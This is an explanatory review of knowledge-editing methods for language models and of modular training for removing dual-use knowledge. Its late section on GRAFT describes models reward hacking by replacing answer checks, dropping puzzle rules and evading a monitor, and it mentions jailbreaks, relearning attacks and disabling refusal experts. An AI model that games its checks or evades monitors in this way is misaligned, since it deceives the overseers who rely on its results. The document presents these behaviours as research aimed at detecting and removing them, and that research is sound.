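*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems for five editing methods in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. Both studies tested facts close to the edit. RippleEdits tests facts at most two steps away, so it does not test whether editing the capital of France alters the population of Poland.

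### How ROME changes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the simplest method to analyse because one formula describes the whole change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it after looking for the activations that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which they added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored activations from a run without noise. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

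Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a store of keys and values. W converts the activations of the block's neurons into the block's output. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations that identifies a subject, and the value v = Wk is the output that carries facts about that subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neuron activations over several short texts that end with that name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, it replaces W with

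Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how strongly the layer's keys vary in each direction, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the new fact is in place. Among all the matrices that satisfy this condition, Ŵ has the smallest total squared error on the existing keys and values.

### How the change reaches other facts

The smallest possible error is not zero. Suppose another subject has the key k. Its output changes by

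Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change the editor intended for the Space Needle. The second is a number that determines how much of this change reaches the other subject. It is 1 when k equals k\*, and 0 only when k\*ᵀC⁻¹k is 0.

In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the keys. If the cosine is 0.3, the other subject receives 30% of the change, in the same direction. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris would also push the other subject's output some way towards Paris. If the cosine is −0.3, the push is the same size but in the opposite direction.

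C can make the leak much smaller or much larger. For example, the keys k\* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and k = (0.5, 0, 0.87) also have a cosine of about 0.3 and overlap only along the first axis. If keys vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the other two, C⁻¹ gives that axis a tenth of the weight, and only about 4% of the change leaks. If they vary ten times as much along the other two axes instead, about 71% leaks. ROME therefore limits changes along directions that many keys use, but this causes larger changes to facts that share an unusual direction with the edited one.

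Superposition makes some overlap between keys unavoidable in a large model. But a leak does not always produce a wrong answer, because the formula describes the output of one matrix and later layers may correct a small change.

The formula also suggests why other facts about the same subject are vulnerable. ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject's name, often before the model has reached the words that specify which fact about the subject is involved. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in" therefore produce the same key there, and both receive the full change. When choosing v\*, Meng and colleagues try to limit the damage by penalising changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". This protects the subject's general identity but not every fact about it.

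Different subjects have more distinct keys, and in Meng and colleagues' tests, edits disturbed facts about other subjects much less. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the proposed new one for 78.1% of questions about similar subjects. That fell to 75.4% after a ROME edit and to 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. This test is easier than the one in RippleEdits because it compares the probabilities of two given answers and doesn't require the model to write the right one. Each edit also starts from a fresh copy of the model.

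### Predicting which facts will change

If a developer could predict which facts an edit would disturb, they could protect or test those facts in particular. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim. For each fact, they calculated the gradient, which describes how small changes to every weight would affect the probability of the answer. GradSim is the cosine similarity between two facts' gradients:

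GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

where q is a question and a its answer. If the gradients are similar, an edit that makes one answer more probable should do the same for the other.

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on questions from RippleEdits whose answers should change after an edit. Its Pearson correlation with how well the edit spread to those questions was as high as 0.85. GradSim also helps explain some strange errors. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, models completed both "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The two statements have very similar gradients, so the edit strengthened the same answer in both. In a bilingual model, facts in Chinese and English had almost no gradient similarity, and edits in one language seldom carried over to the other.

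However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. They interpret this as confirming that GradSim is specific to facts that ought to change. It also means GradSim was not a useful predictor of unwanted damage in these tests.

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses unwanted changes, including changes to facts about unrelated subjects. Its measure, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' residual-stream activations at the last token of each fact's subject, taken from the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for facts. CLaRE requires no gradients, so it was on average 2.74 times faster than GradSim and needed far less memory. The researchers assembled 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects and tested the measure with three models and five editing methods.

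They recorded two effects of each edit on a control fact, which the edit was not supposed to change: the total shift in the model's scores for every possible next token, and the change in the log-probability of the fact's original answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editing methods. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the effects perfectly.

| Model | Effect on the control fact | GradSim | CLaRE |
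|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Shift in all scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Change in original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Shift in all scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Change in original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Shift in all scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 | Change in original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

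CLaRE did better in every comparison, but the way Baser and colleagues chose the pairs of facts may make both measures look more accurate than they are. For each model, they selected 1,000 pairs that covered a wide range of score shifts in a trial with one of the editing methods, AlphaEdit, so they chose the pairs partly by the outcome they wanted to predict. Most pairs in the full collection have a CLaRE similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and edits had little effect on control facts with a similarity below about 0.7. A random sample would therefore contain mostly small shifts, which are harder to rank, and the correlation would probably be lower. The advantage over GradSim is more secure because both measures were tested on the same pairs.

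The results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison of layers, which Baser and colleagues say used the same pairs, CLaRE's correlation with the score shift was only 0.62 to 0.71.

High similarity between two facts raises the risk that editing one will disturb the other, but doesn't guarantee it. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London barely affected the probability of "Stockholm". Baser and colleagues list Kate Winslet's citizenship among the most connected facts in GPT-J, with a similarity above 0.7 to 1,257 other facts. They describe the edit as affecting all of them, but they counted facts with similar activations, not facts that changed after the edit.

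They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The spill-over formula gives a reason to expect a causal link, since it depends on a weighted similarity between keys, and keys are calculated from the residual stream. Huang and colleagues found some support for this in tests on GPT-J, where facts that should have stayed the same became wrong more often when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. But they also used naturally occurring groups of facts, which may differ in other ways.

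### Single edits that wreck a model

Spill-over would normally alter some facts but leave the model otherwise usable. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single ROME edit could sometimes destroy a model's general abilities. After an edit taught GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model wrote nonsense and did little better than guessing on three standard tests. The researchers found facts with similar effects in all three models they studied.

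The usual tests of an edit could miss general damage to the model. When Yang and colleagues changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL, the model passed a check that an unrelated fact had stayed the same. But its perplexity was 6,275, and it answered only 54.6% of questions correctly on a common-sense test with two choices. After another edit, the model failed the check on an unrelated fact, but its perplexity was 68 and it scored 70.8% on the common-sense test. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring perplexity after each edit, which takes little compute and can warn of general damage.

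These collapses might seem to show that some facts share machinery with everything else the model does. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found a more mundane cause in ROME's code. The published formula uses the same key throughout, averaged over several texts. The code used the averaged key k in some places and the key for the original prompt alone, k₀, in others:

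Δ = (v\* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

When the two keys are the same, the divisor is the squared length of one vector, so it is always positive. When they differ, the divisor can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. For example, if C is the identity, k is (1, 0), and k₀ is (0.01, 1), then the divisor is 0.01 and the update is 100 times as large as the change in output it was meant to produce.

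Gupta and colleagues tested two corrected versions of the code, one using the averaged key everywhere and the other using the original prompt's key everywhere. Both prevented sudden collapse, which is good evidence that the mismatch caused it and not either kind of key by itself. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the version with the averaged key had a 97.9% success rate on the edited facts, compared with 62.4% for the original code.

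The correction did not remove spill-over. With the averaged key, GPT-J preferred the true answer for 80.6% of questions about similar subjects when each edit started from a fresh model, but only 59.5% after 5,000 edits to the same model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that general performance still declines as edits accumulate.

The single-edit collapses are therefore poor evidence about shared circuitry, but the coding error cannot explain every collapse. Yang and colleagues also took the facts that had caused trouble and inserted them one after another, using four editing methods in three models. In almost every combination, the model collapsed within dozens of edits. Two of the methods, a form of fine-tuning and a method that trains a second network to predict the weight changes, do not use ROME's formula.

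### What repeated edits do to a weight matrix

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause of gradual collapse in the structure of the weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and produces output along one direction, u. The singular value σ is the strength of the response. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The parts with the largest singular values are called dominant.

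Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B from only their most dominant parts, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on a set of language tests. Some of this could come from guessing, since the tests offer only two or three possible answers. In a more informative experiment, they divided the parts into ten groups, from most to least dominant, and disturbed one group at a time with random changes of equal total size. Changes to the most dominant groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the least dominant had little or no effect.

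A likely reason is that many kinds of text activate the dominant directions, so disturbing them affects most of what the model does. Counting components or neurons would not detect this form of sharing, because a direction can involve every neuron in the block.

The researchers then made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. They used MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads each change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. The edits' success and the model's general performance held steady at first, declined rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the dominant directions gradually rotated and were nearly at right angles to the original ones by the last round.

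The timing fits the proposed explanation only loosely. The overall similarity between the dominant parts of the edited and original matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15, some 500 edits after performance began to fall. If the dominant directions are as fragile as the disturbance experiment suggests, the smaller changes before round 15 may have been enough to do harm. Alternatively, the growing size of the edits may have caused the declines in both similarity and performance. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits made the matrix about 200 times larger by a standard measure of size. A matrix that has grown this much consists almost entirely of edits, so its dominant directions would inevitably be new.

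### Protecting the rest of the model

The spill-over formula suggests an obvious remedy, which is to restrict the update to directions that other facts do not use. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a matrix P that removes every direction used by a sample of protected keys, K₀. Any update of the form Δ = ΔP then satisfies

ΔK₀ = 0

and leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged. The remaining directions are called the null space. The guarantee is exact for keys in the sample and for combinations of them, but other keys can still overlap with the update. There is also a limit to how much the method can protect. If the protected keys use every direction, no update is possible, so an editor must leave some weakly used directions exposed.

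Other methods limit the changes without identifying particular facts to protect. PRUNE limits how much the accumulated edits can disturb the matrix, and RECT regularises each update to reduce its side effects. Zhang and colleagues designed REVIVE, which can be added to any of these. It expresses an update in terms of the original matrix's input and output directions and deletes every term that involves a dominant direction.

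The next table shows results for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, with and without REVIVE. It also includes NSE, a method that edits individual neurons. CounterFact and ZsRE are two standard collections of facts. In the third column, the unedited model scores 89.7%, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | New fact given for reworded CounterFact prompts | True answer preferred for similar subjects, CounterFact | New fact given, ZsRE |
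|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0% → 84.6% | 48.1% → 62.2% | 0.1% → 83.5% |
| PRUNE | 55.7% → 69.5% | 48.6% → 54.8% | 0.0% → 56.6% |
| RECT | 54.9% → 80.0% | 50.6% → 63.1% | 0.0% → 84.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% → 90.1% | 52.3% → 60.2% | 90.6% → 93.4% |
| NSE | 44.4% → 92.3% | 86.1% → 65.7% | 45.6% → 94.4% |

PRUNE and RECT did no better than plain MEMIT over this many edits. AlphaEdit lasted longer, but the models it edited also collapsed on general language tests after 8,000 edits. With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86.3% of their original general performance after all 10,000 edits.

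REVIVE changes which directions the edits affect, so these results are better evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation than the timing of the collapse is. But REVIVE also limits how much the matrix grows. In GPT-J, the layer that grew about 200-fold under MEMIT grew by only about 50% with REVIVE, so some of the benefit could come from smaller edits rather than from protecting the dominant directions. Limiting edits to the same size in randomly chosen directions would help separate the two effects.

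Edits still disturb many related facts even when collapse is prevented. With REVIVE, the models preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 55% to 66% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the unedited model. NSE without REVIVE scored 86.1%, largely because many of its edits did not take effect. Adding REVIVE made its edits more successful but also more disruptive.

Huang and colleagues try to manage this trade-off with a method called Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO). For each edit, JNO first lists related facts that should change and nearby facts that should not. It then chooses new values for the edited fact and all the related ones together, by minimising

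L = Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term favours values that produce the right answers, oᵢ. The second penalises large changes, especially when a fact's key is close to a protected key (large dᵢ). The third penalises very different values for facts whose keys are close together (large sᵢⱼ), because one matrix cannot easily produce very different outputs from similar inputs. JNO then makes the update in AlphaEdit's null space. If the chosen values still do not produce the right answers, it skips the edit.

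On 839 edits from RippleEdits, Llama 3 edited with JNO answered correctly for 72.1% of logical consequences, compared with 63.1% for the best of nine other methods. On two measures of how well other facts survived, JNO scored 72.4% and 63.8%, compared with 58.7% and 49.7% for the best other method. Removing the formula's second term mainly caused more damage to other facts, while removing the third mainly made the edit spread less well. JNO's success rate on the edits themselves was slightly lower, at 96.2% compared with 99.2%, partly because it rejected 3.7% of requests.

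These are worthwhile improvements, but by JNO's own measures, more than a quarter of the facts it should have preserved still changed. It also protects only facts that a person or another model has listed. Baser and colleagues suggest choosing what to protect from groups of facts with high CLaRE similarity, which could include facts about unrelated subjects, but they have not yet built this into an editing method.

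An editor can avoid much of the problem by stating the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues tried this by putting "Imagine that" and the new fact at the start of each prompt. For popular subjects, LLaMA-7B then got 57.2% of the fact's logical consequences right and retained 78.0% of other facts about the subject, compared with 22.0% and 20.6% for ROME. The new fact still interfered with some answers, but it could not affect prompts that left it out. However, someone has to supply every relevant correction each time.

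### Can a better choice of layer help?

If each fact is stored in a particular layer, editing that layer might change the fact with less disturbance elsewhere. Meng and colleagues relied on a version of this idea when they used causal tracing to choose where ROME would edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they compared how strong the causal tracing result was with how well an edit at that layer worked.

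Tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

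ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and when they changed the task to erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in any of these experiments. It also failed to predict which layer would leave similar subjects least affected, so it is little help in avoiding spill-over.

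Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. The model may therefore still hold the old fact elsewhere after a successful edit. This is also a problem for studies that locate a behaviour and then confirm the location by editing there, because the same edit might have worked as well in another layer. The experiments used simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so causal tracing might be a better guide for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

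## Would building separate modules contain failures?

If each capability had its own part of a model, a developer could remove, test or repair that part without disturbing the rest. Deleting a virology module would remove specialist knowledge of viruses but leave general writing intact, and a fault in one module would not spread to the others. Ordinary training does not produce models like this, since circuits for unrelated tasks pass through most of the same MLP blocks. Developers would have to build in the separation.

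The main argument against building separate modules is that reusing circuitry may be what lets models generalise. A model that learns a fact from English text can produce it in Swahili only if the two languages share some representation of the fact. With separate modules, the model might have to learn the same thing several times, each time from a smaller share of the data.

### Gradient routing

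During training, an algorithm works backwards from the model's prediction error to calculate a gradient for each weight. Normally, every piece of text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which text changes which weights.

The developer first labels some of the training text, for example as virology, and chooses the part of the network that may learn from it. The model then makes its prediction as usual, using all its parts. On the way back, a mask multiplies the gradient by 1 where the developer allows learning and by 0 elsewhere. If a is a layer's output and m is the mask, the layer passes on

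m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction is unchanged, but only the fraction m of the gradient flows back through a. Over many examples, what the model learns from the labelled text collects in the chosen part, which the developer can later delete.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They used a method called gradient routing, in which they added neurons, routed learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. They compared the result with data filtering, which means training a new model without the unwanted text. When every woodland story had a label, the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning. When some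 labels were missing, gradient routing removed the ability to handle woodland stories more thoroughly than filtering did. However, it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew as the researchers routed more text.

An incomplete set of labels works better for routing than for filtering, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to an effect they call absorption. Once labelled text has built useful features in the chosen part of the network, those features also respond to similar unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ended up among the words most closely aligned with that dimension.

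A test on a larger model, with 700 million parameters, had mixed results. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on general text. Some of the virology knowledge was evidently separate, but this showed only after the additional training.

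### GRAM's core and modules

In July 2026, the research company AE Studio and Anthropic published a method designed to make deletion cleaner. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It is meant to control access to dual-use knowledge, which can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. A vetted laboratory could use a model with its virology module switched on, while everyone else would use the same model without it.

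GRAM replaces each MLP block with one large core MLP and several small modules, one for each specialised domain. If h is the input to this layer, its output is

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

where E₁ is the core MLP, E₂ to Eₙ are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1. During training, the label on the data decides which module is on, and the developer decides when people use the model.

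When a batch of training text comes from a specialised domain, the model predicts it using the core and that domain's module. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the rest of the shared network learn from it only with a probability that Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread. If auxiliary spread is 0, the domain's batches never change the shared weights.

A second probability, core robustness, sets how often the model also switches on a randomly chosen module when training on general text. That module then learns from the general text too. Without this step, the core would never learn to work alongside the modules. In tests on children's stories, leaving it out gave a compute ratio on general text (explained below) of 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. When a module was on for every batch, the core came to depend on having one, and the ratio with every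 module off fell to 0.79. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 whether every module was off or one was on.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare models by how much ordinary training would have produced the same performance. They first train a baseline model on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on each domain:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants estimated from the data. Another model's compute ratio is the step at which the baseline reached that model's loss, divided by the equivalent step for the finished baseline. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and the other model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, the other model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6.

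This makes domains easier to compare, because a small improvement in loss late in training can take a lot of computation. But a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has 60% of the knowledge. Even a model that has never seen a topic can score well above zero, since predicting the text mostly requires knowing ordinary language. The fairest standard for removal is therefore the score of a filtered model.

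### Tests on stories and specialised knowledge

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one on general stories alone and four on general stories plus one topic each. They also tested whether an attacker could restore a forgotten topic by fine-tuning on 128 short samples of it. The table gives average compute ratios.

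| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The researchers trained each LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on one topic and attached it to a model trained only on general stories. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be uncertain about unwanted topics. DEMix gives each domain its own MLP but has no larger core that is always on.

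GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure. Some topics separated more clearly than the averages suggest. For example, when the model kept stories about aliens and forgot those about deadlines, its ratio on deadline stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. Asked to continue a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

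MaxEnt appeared to remove some of the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. This is a good reason to separate knowledge during training instead of trying to suppress it afterwards.

The second test used 800-million-parameter models and more realistic data. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had about 40 million tokens of text and its own module, a tenth as wide as the core MLP. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general, retained and forgotten domains. Switching off a module increased the error mainly on specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence on nuclear physics, and barely affected ordinary words.

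GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. The attacker in this test had about half a million tokens from each forgotten domain, roughly 1.3% of what the original training used, and could train on them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more data could recover part of the knowledge, as they could from a filtered model.

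They then trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and compared them with filtered models that retained only general text and virology. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind the baseline on the forgotten domains. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which transfers between domains, while larger models learn more that is specific to each domain. These results are encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one training run each. The 5-billion-parameter model also did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients at that size.

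Training five versions of a model, one with no specialised domain and four with one domain each, takes five runs with filtering and one with GRAM, so GRAM needs a fifth of the computation. GRAM's four modules can also be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance held steady when all four were on.

LoRA adapters offer the same fivefold saving and did about as well in the main 800-million-parameter test, so much of the benefit does not depend on gradient routing. GRAM did better in two harder cases. Switching on several LoRA adapters together made performance worse, whereas GRAM's modules combined well. In a separate test with 400-million-parameter models and half of the labels removed, GRAM's ratio on forgotten domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, although GRAM did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). Absorption would explain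 this result, but the researchers have not tested this directly.

### The price of separation

Roland and colleagues measured how much compute isolation requires by varying auxiliary spread in the story model. The table shows the compute ratios at the two extremes of spread.

| | Shared weights never learn from the four topics | Shared weights always learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
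| Retained topics | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Forgotten topics | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Forgotten topics after relearning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

More sharing made the model better at every topic, including the ones it was supposed to forget. With full sharing, it outperformed the baseline on retained topics, but an attacker could restore a forgotten topic almost completely. The researchers used a spread of 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for the realistic domains, so in the realistic test the shared weights learned from half of the specialised batches and the separation was incomplete.

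DEMix separates domains more completely and scores poorly. Roland and colleagues explain that, without a common core, each domain's MLP must relearn basic language, often from very little text.

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps several copies of the same concept. They gave models ordinary English text in up to eight versions, each with its own set of tokens, so "apple" in one had no visible connection to "apple" in another. A model that recognised the versions as equivalent could have learned English once and used it for all of them.

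The models mostly failed to do this. A model that normally has 41.9 million parameters needed about five times as many training steps to reach the same loss with eight versions as with one. More training did not close the gap. In a smaller model, the final loss was 3.93 with one version, 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four. The effect also appeared when the second version was Russian, but not when it was random noise. This suggests that the models were using capacity to learn the structure of a language twice.

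Howe and Wingate showed that a shared solution existed by starting the matching tokens in different versions with identical vectors. The model then learned as efficiently as it did from a single version. Training on paired translations helped much less. The models learned to translate between versions almost perfectly, but in most cases this did not help them predict ordinary text. In a model of about a billion parameters with eight versions, the benefit appeared only when paired text rose from a quarter to half of the training data.

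Separate copies sometimes did better, however. Howe and Wingate trained a small model on facts about 15,000 fictional people, written both as biographies and as questions with answers. When the two formats used the same tokens, the model recalled 18.8% of the facts in biographies. When each format had its own tokens, it recalled 51.5%. A model trained on biographies alone recalled 83.8%. The question format was easier and apparently took up most of the model's capacity when the formats shared tokens, so separation protected the biographies. But with separate tokens, facts learned in one format were almost never available in the other.

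These models had separate vocabularies but shared all their layers, so the experiments measure the downside of duplicating concepts, not of using modules. They still support GRAM's division of labour, in which a common core learns what every domain needs and each module learns only what is particular to its own domain. If a developer moves more out of the core, each module has to relearn more.

### What the modules leave shared

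That division also limits which failures the modules can contain. GRAM's modules share the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), all the attention heads, the core MLP and the final matrix that scores possible next tokens. They also write to the same residual stream. A developer can delete the virology module without harming the model's cybersecurity ability, but damage to the core could harm its abilities in both fields.

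Many of the weaknesses in ordinary models are in these shared parts. Super weights are in MLP blocks that all text passes through, and adversarial suffixes work through attention. Roland and colleagues did not test either failure, but nothing in GRAM's design would prevent them. A jailbreak could still make the model comply with a harmful request. The model's answer would be less useful if the relevant module was missing, but removing the virology and nuclear physics modules would not protect against requests that need only general knowledge.

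Roland and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks. They did not train the models to follow instructions or refuse requests, as developers do with commercial models, and such training might strengthen or weaken the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. For example, a model that understands biology well already knows much of what a specialist in dangerous viruses would need.

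A capable model might also work out missing knowledge for itself or learn it from documents a user supplies. In the online discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues, the reply to this objection was that filtering has the same problem, and that a developer who runs the model can monitor what users give it. Such monitoring would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Modules for behaviour

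Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to behaviour in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They wanted to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. The usual remedy is to penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to a pretrained model and freezes the original weights. When a monitor detects cheating, training on that attempt updates only one set, the "forget" neurons. Otherwise, training updates both sets. After training, the developer deletes the forget neurons. The monitor never changes the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward.

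Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model also had to return the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind. When detected cheating was penalized, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the forget neurons. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22% of the time after they deleted the same neurons.

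This is good evidence that developers can isolate a behaviour as well as a body of knowledge. It does not show that different kinds of cheating share machinery, because the first kind earned so much reward that the model never took up the others. In some smaller tests with a 135-million-parameter model, undetected cheating occurred throughout training, and deleting the forget neurons removed much of it too. Shared machinery could explain that result, and here it would help the developer, since one deletion would disable several kinds of misbehaviour. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence on the mechanism limited.

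Researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the version trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the original model and 80% for a version trained without routing. Each figure comes from a single training run. Without that prompt, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, so GRAFT had little advantage.

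Separation had a drawback here too. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty, possibly because removing the forget neurons also removed some useful skills they had learned. It can also fail if what those neurons learn from detected cheating does not extend to other kinds of cheating. The experiments isolated unwanted behaviour that arose during training, but did not try to place refusal or a model's values in a module.

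### Are mixture-of-experts models already modular?

Many current models already use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the MLP block in each layer into smaller MLPs, called experts. To save computation, a router in each layer selects a few experts for each token, and the model runs only those. If some experts specialised in safety, developers could test and protect them separately.

*SAFEX* (2025) reports evidence of such specialisation, based on comparing which experts several models used most on harmful requests, jailbreak versions of those requests, and harmless requests. Some experts seemed to recognise harmful content, and others seemed to control refusal. Disabling a small group of the experts that seemed to control refusal made the models refuse noticeably less often, so refusal in these models relied heavily on a few experts.

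Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that this kind of specialisation can depend on how researchers count experts. When they recorded only the top-ranked expert for each token in GPT-OSS-20B, a few experts appeared much more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones. But the model uses four of its 32 experts per layer for each token, and the top-ranked one has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared, and the entropy of the selections (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rose by 38%.

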